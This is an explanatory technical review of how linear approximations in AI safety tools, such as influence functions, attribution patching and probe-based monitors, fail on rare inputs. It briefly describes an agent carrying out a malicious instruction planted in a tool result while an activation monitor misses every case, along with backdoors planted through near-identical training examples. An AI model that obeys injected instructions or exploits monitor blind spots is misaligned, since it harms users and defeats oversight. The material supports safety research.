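# Linear approximations in AI safety tools and their failures on rare inputs

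## How a linear approximation can be accurate on average and wrong in rare cases

A linear approximation replaces a complicated function with a simple one whose output changes in proportion to its input, so doubling the change in the input doubles the change in the output. Engineers and statisticians use such approximations because they are quick to compute and people can reason about them, and AI safety researchers use them for the same reasons. The neural networks behind current AI models are nonlinear functions with billions of adjustable numbers, and answering every question about a network by direct experiment is often impractical. Many tools for understanding, monitoring and correcting models therefore use linear approximations.

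Influence functions estimate how a model would differ without a given training example. Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part contributes to an output. Linear probes predict a property such as deception from the model's internal state, and steering vectors shift that state in some direction to change behaviour. Neural tangent kernels predict what further training will do, and first-order constraints are meant to keep further training from weakening safety behaviour. Some estimates of rare harmful outputs extend a straight line from the highest risk scores seen in testing to the higher ones expected in use.

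The linear approximations in these tools can match the network closely on nearly every tested input and still be far off on a few, and those few may matter most for safety.

### Gradients, curvature and the terms left out

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write a neural network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a prompt turned into numbers, and θ is the set of parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. The network computes its output in layers, each turning one vector of numbers into another. The vector at a given layer for a given input is called that layer's activation. Researchers can record every weight and activation, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding the network to complexity, not opacity.

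Suppose the researcher wants to know how some output score f, say the log-probability of a particular next word, responds when an activation a changes by an amount d. The direct way is to make the change and run the rest of the network. The cheap way uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate of a. Each slope gives the rate at which f changes as that coordinate changes, and a single backward pass through the network (the same computation that training uses) produces all of them. Multiplying each slope by the change in its coordinate and adding up the results gives the first-order estimate of the effect. Taylor's theorem shows what this estimate omits:

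f(a + d) = f(a) + gradient·d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as one moves along each coordinate. The number dᵀHd is the curvature in the direction of the step d, multiplied by the square of the step's length, ‖d‖. If the second derivatives change no faster than some rate L along the step, the remainder is at most L‖d‖³/6. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this bound for changes to activations, but the expansion works equally well for changes to weights.

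Doubling the step doubles the first-order term, quadruples the quadratic term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight, so long steps can make a linear approximation inaccurate. Strong curvature in the direction of the step and curvature that changes quickly along the path can also cause large errors. So can a small gradient, because the quadratic term can then exceed the first-order term even when the curvature is modest.

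Adding the quadratic term usually reduces the error, but only if the step is short enough. Zhang and Wang tested five models on a task in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence is about, and swapped one of the names. On the five components that mattered most, the first-order estimates were off by 15 to 22% of the range of true effects. The quadratic term reduced the error for four of the models. For Pythia-410M, a small open model, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was so long that the remaining terms were much larger than the correction.

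A linear approximation can be very accurate for small perturbations. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, built a 32-dimensional linear model of how a perturbation at one layer travels through the later layers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They compared the linear model's predictions with the perturbation's measured effect at every layer, and the average rank correlation was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for the medium one and 0.995 for the large one. Three sizes of one old model family are too few to establish a general rule, but the trend is evidence against any simple claim that bigger networks must be less linear in this respect.

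### Two kinds of linear tool

Influence functions, attribution patching and neural tangent kernels use local linearisation, which approximates a function by taking its gradient at one point and extending it in a straight line. This method doesn't require a collection of examples, but it becomes inaccurate when the step is too large relative to the function's curvature.

To build a fitted linear model, a researcher instead gathers examples, such as activations from honest and deceptive answers, and picks the linear rule that best matches them. Linear probes and most steering vectors are made this way. Fitting does not require the network's gradient, so the rule's accuracy depends on whether new inputs follow it rather than on the curvature at any one point.

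Fitted rules often work because networks seem to store many properties roughly linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that linear directions approximate some human-interpretable properties, often over a useful range. It concludes that the stronger claim, that all properties are clean and universal linear directions, is almost certainly false.

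### A worked example

Let x be a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

f(x) = x + 10·max(0, x − 3)

The function f(x) equals x up to x = 3, and beyond that its slope is 11. The variable x can represent some feature of a prompt, and f(x) the harm in the model's response.

With normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best-fitting line (the one with the least average squared error) equals the average slope of f. The slope of f is 1 for nearly all inputs and 11 for the 0.135% that exceed 3, so the average is about 1.01. The line explains about 98% of the variance of f, but at x = 4 it predicts about 4.1, while the true value is 14.

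About 99% of the squared error comes from the one input in 740 that is above 3. An average weights each error by how often it occurs, so an error of 10 that occurs once in tens of thousands of inputs barely changes the average. Roughly half of all samples of 500 inputs contain nothing above 3, and a line fitted to one of those samples is exactly y = x and fits the sample perfectly.

Local linearisation does no better here. The tangent at x = 0 has slope 1 and predicts 4 at x = 4. A second-order correction doesn't change the prediction, because the function has no curvature at 0. The function bends only at the corner at x = 3, which doesn't affect derivatives of any order at 0. The corner also violates the smoothness condition required for the bound on the remainder. Many networks use smoother functions than max(0, ·), but a sharp enough bend far from the point of linearisation has much the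 same effect.

If the inputs are instead centred on 3, the best line has slope 6. It predicts 13 at x = 4, which is nearly right, but −11 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The line is completely different even though the function is the same. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows more generally that when the true function is nonlinear, the slope of the best line depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the function.

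Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed the best linear replacement for each feed-forward block in three small language models. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. For the first block of llama-160m, the replacement explained 96% of the variance in the block's output. Yet putting it into the model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 76 points, from about 41 in the intact model. Whipp attributes this to the model's sensitivity to small disturbances in its early layers. The damage affects ordinary text, so common failures as well as rare ones can occur despite a high average fit.

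### Rare inputs, large steps and distribution shift

People often run together three different reasons why a linear tool might fail.

A rare input is one with low probability under the data used to build or test the tool. Rare inputs can cause harm even when the inputs in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A developer who tried a million prompts would most likely never come across one of these, but users who sent ten billion would send about a hundred of them. They add that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only common inputs can succeed.

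A large step is a change too big for a local linear approximation, which can then fail even on ordinary inputs. The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* calculates how far an activation can be pushed along a direction before the effect stops being roughly proportional to the push. If s, c and t are the slope, curvature and third derivative along the direction, a push of size α counts as safe while ½|c|α² + ⅙|t|α³ stays below a chosen fraction of |s|α, one half by default. In experiments on language models, a full-strength push (α = 1) failed the post's linearity test on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method, so these failures were not rare.

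Whether a step is too large depends on more than its length. In the worked example, the tangent at −2 gives exactly the right value at 2, four units away. The tangent at 2.9 gives 3.1 at x = 3.1, only 0.2 units away, where the true value is 4.1.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build a tool and the inputs it is used on. Moving the centre of the inputs from 0 to 3 was one such shift, and it made values above 3, which had been rare, half of the data. Shift can make rare inputs common, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two, but it can also make a tool fail on inputs that were never rare. The remedies also differ. Rare inputs require a way to sample or estimate the tail, large steps require shorter steps or higher-order terms, and shift requires data from where the tool is used.

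### What the usual scores measure

Researchers usually judge a detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than by explained variance. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case (a deceptive answer, say) higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector must choose one. The false-positive rate at a given threshold is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

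In the worked example, suppose an input is dangerous if f(x) exceeds 10, which happens when x is above about 3.64. The fitted line ranks every input correctly, since both it and f rise with x, so its AUROC is 1. But an operator who raises an alarm when the predicted value exceeds 10 will wait until x reaches 9.9, and so in practice will catch no dangerous inputs. Lowering the threshold to about 3.7 would fix the detector completely, but finding that threshold requires examples from the tail.

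*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar failure in a monitor for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools. After the agent read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, the monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

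Gao counted false alarms strictly. Each case comprised ten attempts, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, so a 5% rate per attempt would become about 40% per case if the attempts were independent. The number of positive cases also fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Still, these limitations do not easily explain a result of zero out of 38. Any score, linear or not, can rank cases well and still work badly as an alarm.

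*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, points out that as an outcome becomes rarer, a smaller share of flags are correct, even though AUROC stays the same. With an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct if half of all cases are positive, but only roughly 10% are correct if 3% of cases are positive. The share can be much lower for an AI monitor. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches every harmful prompt with a false-positive rate of 1% still raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful prompt it catches.

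### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that linear tools fail where dangerous behaviour is most likely, and that the usual evaluations miss this. This is plausible because developers notice common misbehaviour and train it away, so the misbehaviour that remains tends to occur on unusual inputs, where there is the least data to constrain a linear approximation. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an internal feature that tracks lethality, which might strongly predict whether an AI system will behave catastrophically, yet be almost useless for describing its behaviour on typical inputs. Including such a feature would barely reduce average error, so a method that minimises average error could easily leave it out.

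Rarity alone does not explain the failure. If f(x) were x, the fitted line would be exact at x = 4 however rarely 4 occurred. The function has to bend in the tail, and the dangerous inputs have to lie beyond the bend. A nonlinear method that minimises the same average error could also overlook the feature in the lethality example.

That suggests the first rival explanation, bad training data. A sample with no inputs above 3 contains no evidence of the bend, so even a flexible nonlinear method would have no basis for fitting it. Linearity is the cause only if a more flexible method does better with the same data. In the worked example, it would do better with a million inputs, about 1,350 of them above 3.

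A linear fit may also score poorly because its labels are noisy, so a poor score isn't necessarily evidence of curvature. Buja and colleagues split the error of a linear fit into nonlinearity, the systematic gap between the line and the true average response, and noise, the scatter around that average. Adding noise of variance 1 to the worked example doesn't change the best line, but it cuts the variance the line explains from 98% to about half.

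The linear tool may also be a poor estimate of the correct linear approximation. Whipp trained a linear replacement for GPT-2's second feed-forward block for 3,000 steps and found that it explained about 25% of the variance. The best linear map, computed exactly, explained 95%, so the first figure alone would have made the block seem much more nonlinear than it is. Influence functions can have a similar problem. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings, and listed errors in estimating a product that involves the inverse of the Hessian as one of the causes.

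## Influence functions: estimating what a training example contributed

Safety researchers use influence functions to trace a model's bad behaviour to the training examples responsible for it, so that developers can remove those examples or learn what kind of data to avoid. In an experiment in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, the chat model Llama2-7b complied with 0.24% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless examples barely changed this. After fine-tuning on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, it complied with 90%. Influence functions would be useful in such a case if they could identify the 20 harmful examples.

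The most direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of a million examples would require a million training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of removing each example with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much an estimate depends on single observations, and researchers have since applied them to language models with about 50 billion parameters.

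### Reweighting one example

The derivation here follows Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*. Let L_m(θ) be the model's loss, or error score, on training example m. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. Now give example m an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + (ε/N)·L_m(θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and at ε = −1 the example has disappeared. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

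∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N)·∇L_m(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H·θ′(0) + (1/N)·g_m = 0

where H is the Hessian of J and g_m is the gradient of L_m, both at the trained parameters. The parameters therefore move at the rate θ′(0) = −(1/N)·H⁻¹g_m as the weight grows. Extending that rate in a straight line to ε = −1 reverses the sign. If f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and g_f is its gradient, then

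change in f after removing example m ≈ (1/N)·g_fᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

The rightmost factor, g_m, is the direction in which the loss on the example rises fastest. Training on the example limited how far the parameters moved in that direction, so removing it lets them move further. The inverse Hessian determines the size of this movement, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and very small where it is steeply curved. Multiplying by g_f converts the movement into a change in behaviour, and 1/N accounts for each example being only a small part of the training set.

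The formula is a first-order approximation, even though it contains second derivatives of the loss, because the predicted effect is proportional to the change in the example's weight. It uses the slope at full weight to predict the effect of reducing the weight to zero.

For each behaviour, multiplying g_f by the inverse Hessian is the computationally demanding step. After that, each training example requires only its own gradient and a dot product, but computing these gradients still requires a pass over the whole training set.

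### The exact answer in linear regression

In least-squares regression, which fits a linear rule by minimising squared errors, the effect of removing a training point can be calculated exactly and compared with the influence estimate. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives the true effect as the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its features are. The estimate is 2% too small when h = 0.02, but only a tenth of the true effect when h = 0.9.

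Fitting a line through the origin to 99 points with x = 1 or −1 and y = 0, plus one point at x = 30 and y = 30, gives a slope of 0.90. The line misses the far point by 2.97, so that point's gradient has a size of 30 × 2.97, or about 89. The Hessian is the sum of the squared x values, which is 999. The influence function divides 89 by 999 and predicts that removing the far point would lower the slope by 0.09. Removing it would actually lower the slope by 0.90, to 0.

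The estimate is wrong because it divides by 999, and the far point itself supplies 900 of that. Removing the point leaves 99, and dividing 89 by 99 gives the correct drop in slope, 0.90. If the point's weight is reduced gradually, the slope is still 0.82 at half weight. Nearly all of the drop comes as the weight falls from half to zero, far from the full weight at which the influence function measures the rate of change.

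The leverages of all the points add up to the number of fitted coefficients. With ten coefficients, at most eleven points can have a leverage of 0.9 or more, however large the dataset is. Tenfold errors on single points must therefore be rare, and they would barely change an average over all points. Everything else in the calculation is exact, so these errors can only come from the linear approximation. Among results about influence functions, this is the clearest support for the hypothesis about rare cases.

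Leverage has a counterpart in deep networks. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) studies TRAK, a method that makes attribution tractable by assuming that the network behaves like its linearisation (the neural tangent kernel assumption). The paper proves that an example's leverage, computed from the features TRAK uses, governs how much its attribution scores can shift when the training data change slightly. In a test on data with corrupted labels, the 20% of examples with the highest leverage included 94.1% of the corrupted ones. Leverage is therefore useful for finding faulty examples, but the ones a developer most wants to trace may also have the least stable attribution scores.

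### Removing groups of examples

Developers often suspect a whole batch of data, such as everything from one website or contractor. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, which ignores that similar examples can stand in for one another. Suppose a least-squares dataset contains ten identical points, each with a leverage of 0.09. The estimate for removing any one of them is 9% too small. But their leverages add up to 0.9, so the true effect of removing all ten is ten times the sum of their estimates, even though no single point looks unusual. A backdoor (a trigger phrase that switches on bad behaviour) planted through many near-identical examples could have this structure.

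In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested influence estimates for groups of training examples on five real datasets. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, and built 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they chose many of the groups for their similarity or their high influence. They then retrained without each group and compared the actual effect with the estimate. The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They are therefore accurate enough for deciding which data source to examine first, but not for predicting the effect of removing it.

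Nothing guarantees such a good ranking. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets on which the influence estimate and a more accurate estimate had opposite signs. They also showed that when the removed examples are all copies of a single point, the influence estimate is far too small if few of the remaining examples resemble them. The errors should therefore be worst for groups that contain most of the examples of their kind.

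Koh and colleagues also used a more accurate estimate, the Newton step. It has the same form as the influence function but replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining data, which in the regression example means replacing 999 with 99. The Newton step is exact for least squares. For logistic regression, it came close to the retrained result on most of the datasets they checked, so most of the influence function's error on those datasets came from using the full-data Hessian. The Newton step takes more computation because every group requires a new inverse.

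In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) tried a method that takes less computation. They added the next term of the expansion in the group's weight, which requires one extra multiplication by a Hessian. The term grows with the fraction of data removed and with the difference between the group's curvature and that of the whole training set. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, adding it almost always raised the correlation with retraining by more than 40% when random groups made up over 36% of the data. For groups drawn from the same class, the gain was at least 15%, even when the groups were small.

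However, adding a second-order term improves the estimate only slightly for extreme points. In least squares, it multiplies the influence estimate by about 1 + h, where h is the point's leverage. At a leverage of 0.9, the estimate is then 19% of the true effect instead of 10%. In a small neural network, Basu and colleagues found that neither first-order nor second-order estimates correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining.

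### How much worse is the worst case?

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows. Their setting is logistic regression with Gaussian features: each of n training examples has d features drawn from independent normal distributions. They removed k examples, with k and d both far below √n. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between the two estimates of the new parameters is

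average over random sets: (k + d)·√(kd)/n²

worst set of k examples: (k² + d·√(kd))/n²

When the number of removed examples, k, exceeds the number of features, d, the gap for the worst set is about √(k/d) times the average gap. With 900 removed examples and 100 features, it is about three times as large. When d exceeds k, the term d·√(kd) dominates both expressions, so the worst-case gap is of the same order as the average.

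The gap is a good measure of the influence function's error only if the Newton step is accurate. The Newton step's error is of order kd/n² on average and (k² + kd)/n² for the worst set. When d is much larger than k, both errors are small compared with the gap, so updating the Hessian removes most of the influence function's error. When k is larger than d, the Newton step's error for the worst set has the same order as the gap, so the result does not show that updating the Hessian helps in that case.

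The modest factor of √(k/d) may not carry over to training data that contain a few very unusual documents, because the result is for Gaussian features, which have thin tails. With so many more examples than features, every example has tiny leverage, and none resembles the far point at x = 30. For least squares, Konrad and Kuschnig studied the most influential set of a fixed size as the dataset grows. When the features or errors have heavy tails, so that extreme values are fairly common, the largest influence also follows a heavy-tailed distribution, and a handful of points can have an enormous effect. With thin tails, such extremes are far less likely.

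Rubinstein and Hopkins also analysed rescaled influence functions, a compromise that takes less computation and adds up the Newton steps for removing each example on its own. In least squares this means dividing each estimate by its own 1 − h. That would correct the estimate for the far point but raise the estimates for the ten identical points by only 10%, when the group's estimate needs to increase tenfold. In the Gaussian setting, where such groups do not occur, the rescaled method is almost as accurate as the Newton step on worst-case sets. For large random sets it needs a further factor of n/(n − k). With this factor it roughly matched the Newton step in a test on film reviews, in which a logistic regression classified the fixed outputs of a language model.

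### What changes in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it and that H has an inverse. Deep networks violate all three. Their losses have many minima, and a small change in the data can send training to a different one, which no local gradient can predict. Developers also usually stop training before it converges. Many directions in parameter space are flat, so H has no inverse.

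The usual fix for a singular Hessian is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but slightly changes what it estimates, because λ penalizes moving the parameters away from their current values.

Retraining is also noisy. Two runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order, and the difference can exceed the effect of one example. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the apparent error in removing single examples to this randomness. They also cite an analysis that separates five sources of error: retraining from the old parameters instead of from scratch, damping, incomplete convergence, linearisation, and an inaccurate inverse Hessian product. Of these, only linearisation involves the kind of linearity relevant to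 the hypothesis.

Hong and colleagues tested how much the Hessian calculation matters. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, a setup small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each, about 5,000 runs, and used rank correlation to compare the outcomes with the influence predictions. They then replaced the exact Hessian step by step with the approximations that large models require. One step drops the second derivatives of the network, another ignores interactions between layers, and the last two, EK-FAC and the cruder K-FAC, compress each layer's Hessian into products of smaller matrices.

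More accurate Hessians generally gave better predictions. The final step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC, caused between 35% and 70% of the total error in the Hessian, depending on the network and the length of training. But after 10 passes through the data, dropping the network's own second derivatives accounted for only 3.5% of the Hessian error and 72% of the loss in prediction quality. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for 5% of the loss in quality. Dropping these derivatives linearises the network, so linearity can make predictions worse in a second way, unrelated to how much weight an example loses, at least when training stops early.

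*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested larger networks, starting from the EK-FAC approximation and refining the inverse Hessian product with hundreds of further steps. The correlation between predictions and retraining reached about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the predictions over several independently trained models to reduce noise often raised it to 0.6. For one convolutional network, a type used for images, the two improvements together raised the correlation from 0.25 with plain EK-FAC to 0.6. The formula remained first-order throughout, which means that much of the original error came from poor estimation and random variation between training runs.

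Wang and colleagues also found that good predictions depend on directions of low curvature, which damping suppresses. In a direction where the curvature is one hundredth of λ, damping shrinks the estimated movement about a hundredfold. Features that appear in only a few training examples probably produce many such directions, since little data constrains the parameters there. If so, estimation errors are also largest for rare data, and a failure on rare examples is not by itself evidence against linearity.

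### Tests on language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining language models without selected data. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments). For each model, they trained another without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern, or without those that supported certain facts. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because the removed sentences were plausibly responsible for those correct answers. Then they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by estimated influence, using three approximations of the Hessian, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

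For the largest model trained on general text, the best approximation for each grammatical pattern scored as follows:

| Pattern | Example | Top-ten sentences from the removed set |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |

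For facts, such as the capital of Poland, the best score was 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. A standard keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns and tied with the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the rest.

These scores come from the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct answer and its influence on a matched wrong answer. Ranking by influence on the correct answer alone was not sufficient for reflexive pronouns or for words that need a negation. Someone investigating a real incident may have no such pair of answers.

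An influence function can be right and still get a low score. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" even though it contains no reflexive pronoun. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the relevant facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models must have learned many of those facts from other text that the answer key left out. Sindlinger and colleagues also used a single random seed, and suggest that Concept Influence, a variant that tracks a concept instead of the loss, might give different results. They tested which sentences rank highest, not the predicted size of any effect, so their results cannot show how much of the error comes from linearity.

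The most direct evidence on rare training data comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, which tested whether three influence methods could find the harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. The top-ranked example was harmful in 82.5% to 95% of cases when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but in only 0.1% to 21.2% of cases when 8% was harmful.

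Some of this drop was inevitable, because a random choice would be right 50% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. But on Llama2-7b all three methods scored below 8%, and two of them were right less than 1% of the time, which suggests a systematic fault. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have ranked highest for almost every query. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same length to prevent this kind of problem. The linear approximation could also have contributed, since the 20 harmful examples formed a small group of similar points, and influence functions tend to underestimate the joint effect of such groups.

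A simpler method searched for training examples whose activations resembled the query's. It found a harmful example at least 96% of the time at every ratio, so the information was evidently present in the model. But harmful requests resemble one another, and similarity does not establish that an example caused the behaviour. The comparison shows that influence functions can fail badly on rare data, but it does not show that a nonlinear estimate would do better.

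In logistic regression, most of the error comes from the linear approximation, since updating the Hessian removes most of it. In deep networks, estimation and noise account for a large part of the error, and nobody has cleanly measured what remains. Researchers could measure it by retraining a model with an unusual group of examples at full, half and zero weight, using many seeds for each, and checking whether the effect changes linearly with the weight.

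### Following the training run, or sampling around its end

Unrolling avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Instead of asking how the minimum would move, it follows the effect of an example through the steps of the actual training run. If s_t is the sensitivity of the parameters at step t to the example's weight, then for plain gradient descent

s_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)·s_t − η·g_t

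where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, H_t is the Hessian at that step and g_t is the example's share of the gradient, which is zero when the step doesn't use the example. The first term carries earlier effects forward and the second adds the new one. This requires no inverse Hessian, and it defines the target clearly as the outcome of one particular run.

The drawback of unrolling is that researchers need access to the training run as well as the final model. SOURCE, an approximate form of unrolling, uses several saved checkpoints. Sindlinger and colleagues note that SOURCE and another unrolling method, MAGIC, could more closely match the effect of actually removing a training example. They left both out of their tests because the methods are hard to scale to many queries.

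Bayesian influence functions take a different approach. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start at the trained parameters and wander around them, taking gradient steps with added random noise while a penalty keeps the parameters from straying too far. At each stop they record the loss on every training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the model's performance on the query. The influence is the negative of their covariance:

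influence = −Cov(loss on the training example, loss on the query)

The Bayesian method needs no inverse Hessian, so flat directions are not a problem, and its samples reflect the shape of the loss beyond its second derivatives. But each sample requires running the model on all the training and query examples under study. On small image models, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues timed, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC needs a long setup computation before the first query. EK-FAC is faster again when many queries use the same setup.

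The Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining on small photographs about as well as EK-FAC did, and slightly better when the dataset was small. It did worse in a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The image tests, like those of Hong and colleagues, used random subsets of the data. A random subset rarely isolates the effect of one unusual example, so good scores on these tests are only weak evidence that a method works on rare data.

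Both methods remain linear in the example's weight. Unrolling computes the rate at which the final parameters change with the weight, and the Bayesian method computes the corresponding rate for an average over nearby models. To predict the effect of removing the example, a researcher has to extend that rate from full weight to zero. For the regression line with the far point, both methods predict essentially the same drop as the ordinary influence function, 0.09, but the true drop is 0.90. Updating the Hessian or retraining without the point corrects this error. For a large model, retraining is practical for only a few suspect examples, and a developer could use leverage to help choose them.

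## Attribution patching: estimating which parts of a model matter

Influence functions are hard to check because measuring the true effect of a training example requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Attribution patching also multiplies a gradient by a change, but it predicts the effect of changing an activation inside a trained model. A researcher can make that change, run the model again and measure the true effect without the randomness of retraining. The evidence on when the linear approximation fails is therefore much better for attribution patching than for influence functions.

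Researchers use attribution patching to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Developers use this kind of evidence to guide how they edit and steer models (Tanyel and Ayvaz, *Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). If the method misses an important part, developers may edit or monitor the wrong one.

### Swapping one activation at a time

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a model are responsible for a prediction. For example, a good language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this text and on a contrasting text in which one of the names is different. The researcher then runs the model on the original text again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the contrasting text and lets the later layers recompute. If the log-probability of "Mary" falls sharply, the answer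 depends on information that this component carries.

The component is often an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, or a neuron, a single number inside a feed-forward block. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 144 runs for each pair of texts. Large models have far more neurons than that. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

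Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all these runs with first-order estimates. The estimate for each component is the gradient of the output score with respect to its activation, multiplied by d, the change that the swap would make to that activation. One run on each of the two texts gives d for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so estimating all the components takes only three passes.

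The approximation works better for some output scores than for others. According to *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), most effects are linear and additive in the logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Probabilities are exponential in the logits, so they exaggerate some effects and hide others. The method is useless with the KL divergence, a popular score that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. This score is at its minimum, zero, before any swap, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

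Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to the connections between components. They tried to recover circuits, the small networks of components that carry out a particular task, for three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Attribution patching did better overall than ACDC, a slower method that uses exact swaps. But when they compared estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes code documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance and were typically about twice the exact effects. When they made the swap gradually for one badly overestimated connection, the effect levelled off partway, so the initial slope gave too large an estimate. The ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong, as with influence estimates for groups of training examples.

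### How a flat softmax hides an important component

Attribution patching can also make an important component look irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these misses to the softmax function inside attention heads.

For the current position in the text, an attention head computes a vector called a query, and for each position it can draw on, a vector called a key. The dot product of the query and a key gives that position a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head takes information from each position in proportion to its weight. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to

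weight = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where z is that key's score minus a constant that depends on the other scores.

Suppose z is 6 on the original text and −6 on the contrasting one. On the original text the weight is 0.998, so the head takes nearly all its information from this position. The slope of the curve there is the weight times one minus the weight, or about 0.0025. The swap changes z by −12, so attribution patching predicts that the weight will change by −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03. The weight actually falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The estimate is 34 times too small, and if the output depends on this weight, the key will appear to matter very little.

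The failure in this example can also happen on ordinary text, where an attention head can put nearly all its weight on one word. The linear estimate fails because the step is large and starts where the curve is almost flat.

AtP\*, the 2024 remedy, recomputes the softmax exactly for each swapped query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would use the correct change of −0.995. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

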